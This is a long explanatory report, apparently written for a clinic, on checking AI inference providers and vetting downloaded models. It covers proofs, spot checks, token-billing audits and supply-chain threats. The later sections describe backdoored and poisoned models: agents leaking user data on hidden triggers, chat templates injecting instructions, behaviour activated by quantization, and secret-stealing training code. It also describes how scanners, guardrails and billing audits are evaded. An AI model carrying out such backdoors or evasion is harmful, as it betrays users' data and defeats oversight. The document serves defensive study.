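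Proof systems for language models apply related random checks to the whole computation. The provider has to do far more work, because it must commit to intermediate values throughout the model and express steps such as softmax in exact whole-number arithmetic. In Baser and colleagues' comparison, the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove the 10-second run of the 13-billion-parameter model, about 79 times as long as the run. Checking the proof took 4 seconds.

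That ratio may understate the time needed to prove long answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to prove one pass through the model, and a model normally makes one pass for each token it generates. Proving 2,000 tokens separately would take more than 18 days, but the provider can avoid this by proving many tokens together once the answer is complete.

*Sable* (November 2026) proved the computation for a sequence of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds, or roughly 0.02 seconds per token, after about 24 minutes of one-time preparation on each machine. All but 16 of the tokens were in the prompt, but the split between prompt and answer hardly affects the proving time. Sable doesn't have a zero-knowledge mode yet, so its proofs don't guarantee that the weights stay secret.

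Other results from 2026 involve much smaller models on ordinary processors. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters, or about nine minutes for 512 tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times for 16 tokens of 104 seconds with the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds with GPT-2 Large. Increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time only 1.8-fold, so longer texts take less time per token. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so several machines can share the work, but its estimate of two minutes for GPT-2 on 12 accelerators is a projection from smaller tests.

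If a provider keeps its model's weights secret, a proof shows only that it used the weights it committed to, which could belong to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Attestation has the same gap. An independent evaluator could close it by testing the committed model and publishing the results. Later proofs would then show that customers were getting the model the evaluator had tested.

A proof that takes 803 seconds on an accelerator costs about $0.45 at $2 an hour. If the provider had to prove only a random 1% of its answers, proving would take an average of 8 seconds per answer, which would still add 79% to the cost of a 10-second run.

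### Making cheating unprofitable

Most of these checks cost too much to apply to every answer, but checking a few at random can be enough if the penalty for cheating is high. Suppose that cheating saves the provider g per answer, the customer checks a share c of answers, and each check catches a share d of cheats. With a penalty P, the provider loses c × d × P on average each time it cheats. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

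P > g / (c × d).

If a cheat saves $0.01, the customer checks 1% of answers and the check catches 95% of cheats, the penalty has to exceed

0.01 / (0.01 × 0.95) ≈ $1.05.

This penalty is 105 times the saving, so a refund for one answer would rarely be enough. If the customer checked 10% of answers, a $0.11 penalty would be enough.

The provider mustn't know which answers the customer will check until after it has sent them. The customer also needs a way to collect the penalty. A contract may be enough with an established company, but an anonymous reseller could disappear when caught, so it would have to pay a deposit in advance. If the reseller can send 100,000 answers before the first check is complete, it can save $1,000 by cheating on all of them, so the deposit has to be more than $1,000.

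Large-scale cheating is easy to catch. With the numbers above, a provider that cheats on every answer has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection over 500 answers. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 perfectly accurate checks would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that cheats on only 0.1% of answers. The number of checks needed is the same whether the provider sends a million answers or a billion.

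Spot checks are much weaker against a single important false answer, just as they are against a database host that hides one note, and the doctor may act on the answer before the check is complete. The attacker's gain may also be unrelated to the cost of computing. If changing one answer were worth $1,000 to the attacker, the penalty would have to exceed $105,000.

The clinic could use Token-DiFR to check every answer before the doctor sees it, but it would need to run its own copy of the model all day, and it could then use that copy instead of the provider. Checking every answer makes more sense with a method like TensorCommitments, which doesn't need a second full run.

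False alarms limit how harsh the penalty can be. Suppose an honest provider sends a million answers a year, the customer checks 10,000 of them, and the check has a false-alarm rate of 1%. About 100 checks will fail. At a penalty of $1.05 per failure, the provider loses $105, which it can treat as a business expense. If one failed check ended the contract, no sensible provider would agree to the terms. The customer should repeat a failed check with more tokens before imposing a serious penalty.

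The table compares the methods. If the weights are secret, every method except zero-knowledge proofs requires the provider to give the weights to a checker that both sides trust.

| Method | What a pass shows | Main cost | What the customer has to trust | Can the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The recorded model and settings produced the same numbers | One rerun per checked answer, and detailed records | The checker's copy of the model | No |
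| Token-DiFR | The tokens fit the advertised model and the seed | One pass over each checked answer | The checker's copy of the model | No |
| Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC | The model gives these hidden states for this text | One pass, and usually a few bytes per token | The checker's copy, and that the model wrote the text | No |
| SVIP | A classifier found nothing unusual | 20 KB per token, and hours of training per model | The classifier | No, it is designed for open models |
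| TensorCommitments | The sampled parts of the run are correct | About 1% more time for the provider | The one-time setup and the random sampling | No |
| VeriLLM | Most of the chosen nodes agreed | About 8% more computing with three checkers | An honest majority, and every node that sees the text | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the answer | Often minutes of computing per proof | The cryptography, and that the commitment is to the right model | Yes |

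## Checking the number of tokens billed

A provider can run the model it advertises and still overcharge. The clinic pays a fixed price per token, and the provider counts the tokens. Tests that check for a cheaper substitute model don't catch this, because the answers come from the advertised model.

The provider can overstate the token count by claiming that the model used more tokens to write the visible answer than it did, or by charging for hidden reasoning that never took place.

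### One word, two prices

A tokenizer's vocabulary contains long pieces of words as well as the shorter pieces that make them up, so the same text can be split in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that names Damascus as the world's oldest city. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the word could cost:

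- "Dam" + "ascus": 2 tokens, $0.00002
- "Da" + "ma" + "s" + "cus": 4 tokens, $0.00004

The customer gets the same eight letters either way. A provider that doubled every token count would turn a $1,000 bill into a $2,000 one. It could also advertise half its competitor's price per token, report twice as many tokens and earn the same amount per answer, while attracting customers who compare only advertised prices.

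### How much a provider could add without suspicion

One remedy would be to make providers publish the probability of every token they report. Many providers use top-p sampling, which picks only from the most likely tokens. With p = 0.95, the software takes tokens in order, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, and ignores the rest. If the probabilities are 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the first three add up to 96%, so the software can never pick the fourth token. A customer who found that token in the report would know the report was false.

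Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest split to overcharge. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible and reports the true count if it isn't. On 600 prompts to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a provider using the program could overcharge by up to 11.2% with p = 0.99, 1.8% with p = 0.95 and 0.28% with p = 0.90. The extra revenue usually exceeded the cost of running the check.

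These results are for a temperature of 1.3. The program worked only at temperatures above 1.0, which are common in creative writing, but a clinic would normally use a lower setting. However, these limits apply only to providers that publish truthful probabilities. If a provider keeps its probabilities secret, the customer can't prove from a single answer that the token count is wrong.

### Charging by the character

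Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead. They look for a pricing scheme under which a provider never gains by misreporting a split. Every split of a text must then cost the same, because otherwise the provider would report the most expensive one. If the price of a text is the sum of its tokens' prices, a token must therefore cost as much as its separate characters:

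price("Dam") = price("D") + price("a") + price("m").

If all characters have the same price, the only scheme that works is a fixed price per character.

This makes an honest provider's profit less predictable, because its computing costs still depend on tokens. Suppose that a provider charges $10 per million tokens, spends $8 and sells text that averages four characters per token. To keep its average income, it would charge $2.50 per million characters. A million tokens would then bring in:

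- at 4.5 characters per token: $11.25, a profit of $3.25
- at 2 characters per token: $5.00, a loss of $3.00

In tests with the small Llama model, a provider with an average margin of 20% still made a profit on 92.4% of answers. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, including many in languages other than English. The proof allows different prices for different characters, so a provider could charge more for the characters of those languages. The scheme would also reward providers for developing tokenizers that pack more text into each token.

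Charging by the character doesn't solve the problem of hidden reasoning. The customer can't count characters it never sees, so the provider could overstate them as easily as tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could also make the model write longer answers.

### Charges for reasoning that customers can't see

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Many providers charge for these steps but hide them, partly to stop competitors from training on them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens". In the paper's example API call, the model used 2,624 tokens for reasoning and about 326 for the answer, so the customer could see only about 11% of the output they paid for. Overstating the number of reasoning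 tokens by 20% would have added 525 tokens to the bill and raised the output charge by 18%.

The provider could report a false token count. If it expected an audit, it could also pad the hidden text to match that count, using material that took almost no computation to produce.

### Auditing hidden tokens

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed an audit that reveals only part of the hidden reasoning:

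1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens.
2. It computes an embedding of each token and each block, using an embedding model that the auditor chose.
3. It arranges hashes of these embeddings in a tree and sends the auditor the single hash at the top, which commits it to every token.
4. The auditor samples 30% of the blocks and about a tenth of the tokens in each, and checks that they belong to the tree.
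5. Two small classifiers judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

The tree exposes a provider that claims more tokens than it committed to, and the classifiers check for padding. The better version of the audit detected padding 94.7% of the time on average when the padding was three times as long as the real reasoning, but 40.1% of the time when only 10% of the tokens were forged.

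Honest reasoning can look suspicious too, because models explore ideas they later abandon. The classifier that compares blocks with answers wrongly flagged about 12% of genuine samples. To protect honest providers, the auditor checks more blocks after a failure and accuses the provider only if every round fails, but this also gives a dishonest provider more chances to pass. An honest provider that fails every round has to reveal its reasoning to clear itself. The audit also can't begin without the provider's cooperation.

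PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, needs less from the provider. It uses the question and the answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been, and flags bills that are far from the estimate.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a third audit, for cases where the text is visible but it is uncertain how the text was split into tokens. The auditor keeps a running score that rises when the provider reports more tokens than expected. In the usual setting, an honest provider's score has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The paper proves that the audit eventually catches any provider that misreports, whatever its strategy.

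*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ways for a dishonest provider to pass all three audits. When reasoning is hidden, the provider could report several times the true token count. CoIn checks whether text is relevant to the answer, but relevance doesn't prove that the model wrote the text while working on that answer. PALACE relies on answers and training data from the provider. The third audit's guarantee applies only in the long run, and over 1,000 answers its estimates were inaccurate enough to allow substantial overcharging.

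Hoque and colleagues made CoIn harder to fool by choosing the classifier only after the provider had committed to its text. This cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. Counting the tokens inside an enclave would be more reliable and would settle disputes about how visible text was split into tokens. For hidden reasoning, the enclave also has to run the model, because the provider could otherwise give it padded text and get a valid receipt.

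### Signed receipts for every call

An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, which creates more opportunities for overcharging. A router could count one receipt twice and leave out another, making the total wrong even though every receipt on the bill was genuine. Du, Feng and colleagues designed a system called TokenProv to prevent this, described in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (November 2026).

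The customer first signs limits on calls, tokens and spending. The router and the provider then sign a record of each call the provider accepts, and the provider signs a receipt with the token counts and the charge. An auditor matches accepted calls to receipts one to one and recalculates the bill. If the router omits a receipt, the provider can submit its own copy of the record.

A signature shows who reported a count but not whether it is correct. TokenProv therefore also requires either an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof linking the count to the model's run. The provider can commit to the data immediately and produce the proof only if an auditor asks for it. In a test with eight calls, deferring the proof cut the delay from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

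With signed receipts, the system handled between 94.4% and 107.4% as many requests as an ordinary service, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. Those speeds don't include proving an entire run of a large model, which still takes a lot of computation. The customer's agent software, the router and the provider would all have to adopt the system.

### Making the model write more

A provider can also raise the bill while reporting every token accurately. It could add a hidden instruction to consider the question from several angles, or train the model to give longer answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on four open models. Each method made answers at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.88 percentage points.

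The largest increase was 720-fold, but the questions were multiple-choice, and because no answer could exceed 4,096 tokens, the original answers must have averaged fewer than six tokens. A doctor would probably notice if a one-paragraph answer became ten times as long.

A provider can more easily lengthen a model's reasoning unnoticed when that reasoning is hidden. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that providers have a financial incentive to choose strategically how much computation a model uses for reasoning. Extra reasoning can also improve the answer, so it is hard to say when billing for it becomes overcharging.

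Chen and colleagues also built a test that customers can run without the provider's help. It sends 20 questions twice, once as they are and once with a request to show the steps. An ordinary model writes much more the second time. If the provider is already lengthening its answers, the request adds little. Each question gets a score:

- 2 points if the second answer is no longer than the first
- 1 point if it is up to 60% longer
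- 0 points if it is more than 60% longer

The test flags the service if the three highest scores add up to 3 or more. It caught 85.1% of manipulated services, averaged over different shares of manipulated requests. The false alarm rate averaged below 2% but reached 7.3% for one model with a harmless system prompt.

### Overcharges on real bills

There appears to be no documented case of a provider deliberately overstating its token counts or padding hidden reasoning. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because customers have few ways to detect either practice.

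The closest evidence comes from tests of 15 live services. Chen and colleagues flagged seven, but say this doesn't prove intent. Six of the seven scored exactly 3, the lowest score that gets a service flagged. The test flagged seven of the ten services that advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models and none of the four that advertised the older GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may explain more without being asked, which could raise their scores, and the researchers set the threshold using open models. Running the test on OpenAI's own service would help show whether the models themselves or the services caused the high scores.

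Lin and colleagues audited ten commercial routers and found that two charged more for GPT-4o than their own published prices and token counts implied. One overcharged by 7.6% and the other by 62.8% ($11.09 instead of $6.81). These discrepancies are in the price, not the token count, and the researchers don't know whether they were deliberate. A third router reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's own service did on the same prompts. It may have inflated the count, but a different model or different settings could also explain the gap.

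Billing errors happen. In April 2026, customers complained in Google's developer forum that their Gemini costs had jumped although they were using it less. According to an update in the thread, *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), work was under way to identify affected users and correct their bills. Nothing in the update suggests that the errors were intentional. Vaudit, which sells audits of AI bills and so has a commercial interest in such stories, describes an error on Amazon's Bedrock service that turned a $50 test into a $58,000 bill in March 2026. It says Amazon corrected the error after the developer supplied data.

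### Checks the clinic can make now

The easiest check is to recount the visible tokens. The clinic's model is published, so the assistant can run the model's tokenizer on every answer and compare the monthly total with the bill. Small differences are normal because the model sometimes splits text into tokens differently than the tokenizer does, and the provider may count a marker at the end of each answer. If the clinic counts 1,000,000 tokens, a bill for 1,004,000 is no cause for concern, but one for 1,112,000 needs an explanation. For a closed model, the clinic may have to rely on the developer's own counting tool, which can help it detect overcounting by a dishonest router but not by the developer.

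The clinic can also recalculate the price with the formula that Lin and colleagues used:

expected cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price.

Cached tokens are parts of earlier requests that the provider can reuse and usually sells at a discount. The researchers' test on OpenAI's own service used 139,025 input tokens, 67,705 of them cached, and 201,060 output tokens. At $2.50 per million input tokens, $1.25 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the cost is

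$0.18 + $0.08 + $2.01 = $2.27,

which matches the actual charge. The clinic should keep its own log of requests as well, so that it can find duplicate charges and charges for calls that failed.

If the clinic uses a model with hidden reasoning, it can send the same 100 invented questions every month and record the number of reasoning tokens. If the standard deviation of the lengths is 40% of the average, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 4%, and the difference between two months has a standard error of 4% × √2 ≈ 5.7%. A 20% rise is then unlikely to be chance, but a 5% rise could easily be. Even a real rise may come from a new model version or a changed default setting rather than overbilling. The check also misses a provider that has inflated the count from the start, though comparing several hosts of the same model may reveal that.

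A limit on output tokens caps the cost of each answer, but one set too low could cut off a warning about warfarin. The clinic's own software should also track total spending and stop at a fixed amount. The provider's cap may not be enough, since billing caps had not accounted for the overcharged amounts, according to the update in Google's forum.

The clinic can count all the output tokens if it chooses an open model and a provider that returns the full reasoning. If the provider also returns the exact tokens and accepts a seed, the clinic can replay some answers on a trusted copy of the model with Token-DiFR to check whether the model produced them.

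## Vetting a model before running it yourself

If the clinic runs a 14-billion-parameter model on its own server, it no longer needs a router or an inference provider. It still depends on the model supplier. The clinic can examine all of the supplier's files for as long as it likes, but nobody can work out everything the model will do by reading its billions of weights.

### What a hostile supplier could put in a release

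| Part of the release | What it could hide | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Program code, or a file format that can contain code | Commands that copy files or passwords | When the clinic loads the model |
| Chat template | Extra instructions to the model | When a message contains a chosen word |
| Weights | A backdoor | When the trigger appears |
| Weights | Harmful behaviour that the original version doesn't show | After someone quantizes the model |
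| Weights or code | A way to memorise private training data | After the clinic trains the model further |

A chat template is a small program that combines the system prompt, the conversation and the tool descriptions into the single text that the model receives. An attacker could write a template that adds an instruction to ignore drug interactions whenever a message mentions warfarin. The weights would be unchanged, so examining them would not reveal the instruction.

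Harmful behaviour can stay hidden until a model is quantized, because rounding turns many different weights into the same value. With steps of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. A supplier can therefore look for a set of 16-bit weights that passes tests but rounds to a harmful 4-bit model.

Further training can also activate hidden behaviour. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attacker who trains a backdoor into an image-processing model and suppresses it before release. The backdoor becomes active when users train the model on their own data.

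A backdoor can also make a model more likely to leak private information. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), researchers trained four models to behave differently when a prompt began with a trigger word. The models protected private information on ordinary prompts but leaked more of it when the trigger was present.

An honest supplier could release a backdoored model without knowing it, because much of the training text comes from the internet. War on the Rocks cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters.

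### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a nearly identical one, x′, that gets the opposite decision:

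h(x′) = −h(x),

where h is the classifier, +1 means approve and −1 means refuse. The company could then sell rejected applicants a small change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

The first of their two constructions works with any classifier. The altered classifier checks whether the application contains a valid digital signature, hidden for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, and reverses its decision if it does. Without the key, nobody can forge a signature, so nobody can find even one application on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. This guarantee assumes that the bank can only submit applications, because a bank that could look inside the classifier might notice the signature check.

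The second construction works even if the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm correctly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. An efficient test could tell the result from a clean classifier only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

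Goldwasser and colleagues proved the second result only for two simple kinds of classifier, one based on random wave-like functions and one with a single hidden layer. The proof doesn't establish that the supplier of a language model, which has dozens of layers, could hide a backdoor equally well from someone with the weights. It also isn't evidence that any published model has a backdoor. The first construction matters more for the clinic because it means that no number of successful question-and-answer tests can rule out a backdoor.

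*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of the training examples. The attacker can plant such a backdoor only if the training procedure can learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, and in that case a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same procedure. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

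This doesn't help the clinic much. The clinic has no examples of triggers to learn from, and Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule of a backdoor already known to exist, not discovering one. The result also doesn't cover a supplier that writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

### A backdoor that survived further training

Training a downloaded model on the clinic's own clean data may not erase a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that handle customer service tasks or browse websites. After this training, the agents still sent the user's private information to an attacker's server when the trigger appeared in something they read, such as a hidden element of a web page.

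Further training on thousands of clean examples did not remove this backdoor. The customer service agents still leaked data on more than 90% of tasks with the trigger, and the web agents leaked data on every such task. The agents got better at their ordinary work at first, so a developer who tracked only task success would have thought the training was working.

In a separate experiment, they measured how many poisoned examples an attacker had to add to about 4,000 clean ones to plant the backdoor in a customer service agent:

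- 40 examples: no leaks
- 80 examples: leaks on 1.0% of tasks
- 100 examples: leaks on 97.1% of tasks

Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, missed nearly all of the poisoned customer service examples. The best one flagged 7.8% of them, but it also flagged 51.8% of the harmless examples. Rewarding a backdoored agent for completing tasks raised its success rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its leak rate stayed above 99% because an agent can leak data and still complete the task.

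### Stealing the data used for further training

If the clinic trains the model on its patient notes, a hostile supplier may be able to recover some of them. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that altered weights can let an attacker reconstruct individual training examples. A separate 2024 paper with the same main title used altered weights to determine more reliably whether a particular record was in the training data.

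In later attacks, the attacker only needs to be able to ask the finished model questions. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a special instruction by repeating, word for word, a training question that began with a given word. After someone else trained the model on new data, the same instruction made it repeat questions from that data. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly, or 94.9% when the attacker already knew every opening word.

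Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that would give the backdoor away. They asked models with 7 billion parameters for their training questions in different words from the attacker's:

| Model | Questions recovered with the tester's wording |
|---|---|
| No backdoor | 4.6% |
| Backdoor with an ordinary instruction as its trigger | 26.7% |
| Backdoor with a nonsense phrase as its trigger | 6.2% |

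The attack recovered 35.9% with the nonsense phrase itself, so an attacker who chose such a phrase would lose little and be much harder to catch. Longer training could make the theft easier. Adding enough noise during training to prevent the theft often made the model much less useful.

The attack depends on the model learning to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in some training software. The clinic can change this setting so that the model learns to predict only the answers. That should stop it from memorising questions, but the answers may contain patient details too.

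The setting wouldn't stop hostile code. The code in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* searches the training data for patterns typical of passwords, keys and ID numbers. It trains the model to reproduce each match in response to a numbered request, and leaves this extra training out of the error figures that the training software displays. The supplier later sends the model the numbered requests and uses a check code in each reply to tell real secrets from invented ones. In the main tests, the attack recovered more than 98% of secrets exactly.

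The training computer didn't need an internet connection, because the model itself carried the secrets out. To retrieve them, the supplier has to be able to query the finished model, so a clinic that lets only its own doctors use the model is much safer than one that puts it behind a chatbot on its website.

### Safe files and no unknown code

Before loading a model, the clinic should check its file format. Older model files often use pickle, a format from the Python programming language that can run commands when the file is opened. The clinic should accept weights only in a format like the newer safetensors, which stores nothing but the weights and a short description of them.

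It should also refuse models that need their publisher's code to run, if it can. This rules out many popular models. The secret-stealing study found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, required users to run such code. The study also cites a count of more than 45,000 collections with code that runs automatically, on five sites that don't isolate that code.

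Many of these models also work with widely used inference programs that include their own code for the model. If the clinic has to run the supplier's code, someone should read it first, though the audits in the study missed the secret-stealing code.

### Why a signature on the original doesn't cover the quantized copy

The supplier can publish a signed list of hashes, and the clinic can check its download against the list. A match shows that the files came from the supplier and that nobody has changed them since. This stops an attacker from passing off an altered copy of a well-known model uploaded under a similar name. Like the hash check inside an enclave, this check identifies the files but doesn't show that they are harmless.

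Most people who run models on their own machines download a quantized copy, often made by someone other than the supplier. The supplier's signature doesn't cover that copy. Whoever made it can sign it, but they could just as easily sign an altered one. To check that the copy came from the supplier's original, the clinic would have to quantize the original itself and get exactly the same file.

The 198 collections that Liu and Tsai examined don't record enough information for this. To find out what was missing, the researchers tried to recreate eight quantized files from four collections. They succeeded with only one when they used just the information the publisher had disclosed. After they added two undisclosed details, including how many bits the publisher had used for each part of the model, they succeeded with seven on the type of processor that most PCs use.

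The other was whether the quantization program multiplied and added in one step or two. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 + 0.004 gives:

- in two steps: 1.2321 rounds to 1.23, and 1.234 rounds to 1.23
- in one step: 1.2361 rounds to 1.24

Tiny differences like this change some of the quantized weights, so copies made honestly on different machines often don't match. A checker who tolerates these differences can also miss deliberate tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 2 million small changes could pass as normal variation. With a few carefully chosen changes, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical checks didn't detect the tampering.

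One setting in the quantization software would make most copies identical across the machines tested. It raised perplexity by only 0.06%, but it isn't the default.

The clinic can avoid the problem by downloading the signed 16-bit original, about 28 GB for its model, and quantizing it to about 7 GB itself. It then doesn't have to trust whoever made the quantized copy. But if the supplier designed the original to misbehave after quantization, the signature would still be valid and the clinic's own quantization would produce the harmful model.

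### Templates, scanners and behavioural tests

A chat template is usually short enough for a person to read. The clinic should look for conditions that depend on what a message contains, and for instructions unrelated to formatting. It can also print the template's full output for a few sample conversations and compare it with the supplier's documentation. Quantized files often contain their own copy of the template, so the clinic has to check the copy in the file it will run.

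Scanning the weights is less useful. Boisvert and colleagues tested a scanner called Watch the Weights, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags tasks that deviate from it. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all harmless web tasks. At a 97% rate, the clinic would get 194 false alarms a day if its assistant handled 200 harmless requests. The researchers blame the false alarms on their examples of normal activity, which differed from the real tasks. The clinic could use its own requests as examples instead, but if some already contained the trigger, the scanner might learn to treat an attack as normal.

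Behavioural tests can find a trigger only if they happen to include it. Suppose that the clinic's doctors prescribe 2,000 different drugs and that the model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. The number of prompts needed to try every possible trigger depends on its type:

- one drug name: 2,000
- two drugs in the same request: 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 ≈ 2 million
- any sequence of three tokens: 128,000³ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵

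The first is easy, the second would take a busy server days or weeks, and the third is impossible. So the clinic should focus on words that could plausibly matter to an attacker, such as drug names, the clinic's own name and the names of its tools. It should test the model in exactly the form it will use, after quantization and any further training. It can also send the same questions to a model from an unrelated supplier and have a doctor review the disagreements.

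### Cutting the model off from the network

The clinic can limit the damage from a backdoor it hasn't found by running the model on a computer that has no internet access and connects only to the assistant and, if necessary, the patient database. With this setup, the agents in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments could not have sent data to the attacker's server.

A backdoored agent could still do harm with the tools it has. Boisvert and colleagues mention deleting data, changing permissions and sending sensitive text through an approved email account. The clinic's assistant should therefore have only the tools it needs. Isolation also doesn't stop a model from drafting a dangerous prescription, so the clinic still needs the doctor's approval and the drug-interaction check that protect it against a dishonest router.

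### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Two recent American disputes are about how much a supplier's ability to tamper should matter when there is no public proof that it did. In November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. They argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities of its developers, who increasingly answer to Beijing. Because anyone can adapt and rename a model, it is also harder to trace than the telecommunications equipment from China's Huawei that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace.

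The report's case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. This keeps customers' data off Alibaba's servers, but it doesn't remove anything Alibaba might have put in the weights.

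Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises an August article in Rest of World, reports that no backdoor had been publicly documented in any major Chinese model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Rest of World that companies can deal with the risk without a ban by training the censorship out of Chinese models and labelling products built on them. But censorship is easier to remove than a secret backdoor, because a developer can see whether it has gone.

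The closest thing to public evidence of tampering concerns insecure code. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code in response to particular prompts. It appears to refer to a study by the consultancy Booz Allen that tested five models under 27 trigger conditions. Because the models often refused, the study scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, or 30%. Even if the difference is real, it could be an accidental effect of training.

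The chairs also describe break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker whose tool used a DeepSeek model. This was misuse by a user, and it would have been possible with a model nobody had tampered with. The committees may have evidence the public can't assess, because they received classified briefings and the report has a classified annex.

Some concerns about Chinese models don't depend on tampering. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that widespread use of these models creates dependence and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". War on the Rocks points out that models from other countries are also hard to audit, and warns against copying China's protectionism.

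### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The other dispute involves an American supplier, Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

The government made the two designations under separate laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court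 upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box" at the hearing. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon on more practical grounds, arguing that if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on, commanders can't be sure the system will be available.

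Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

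There appears to be no public evidence that Anthropic sabotaged Claude or planted a backdoor in it. The dispute began over terms of use, and the security argument is about what the company could do.

Every supplier has some ability to tamper with its model, wherever it is based. The supplier of a downloaded model can tamper with the clinic's copy only before release, while one that also runs the model can change it at any time. The clinic therefore counts the ability to tamper as access in its ranking, not as part of a supplier's record.
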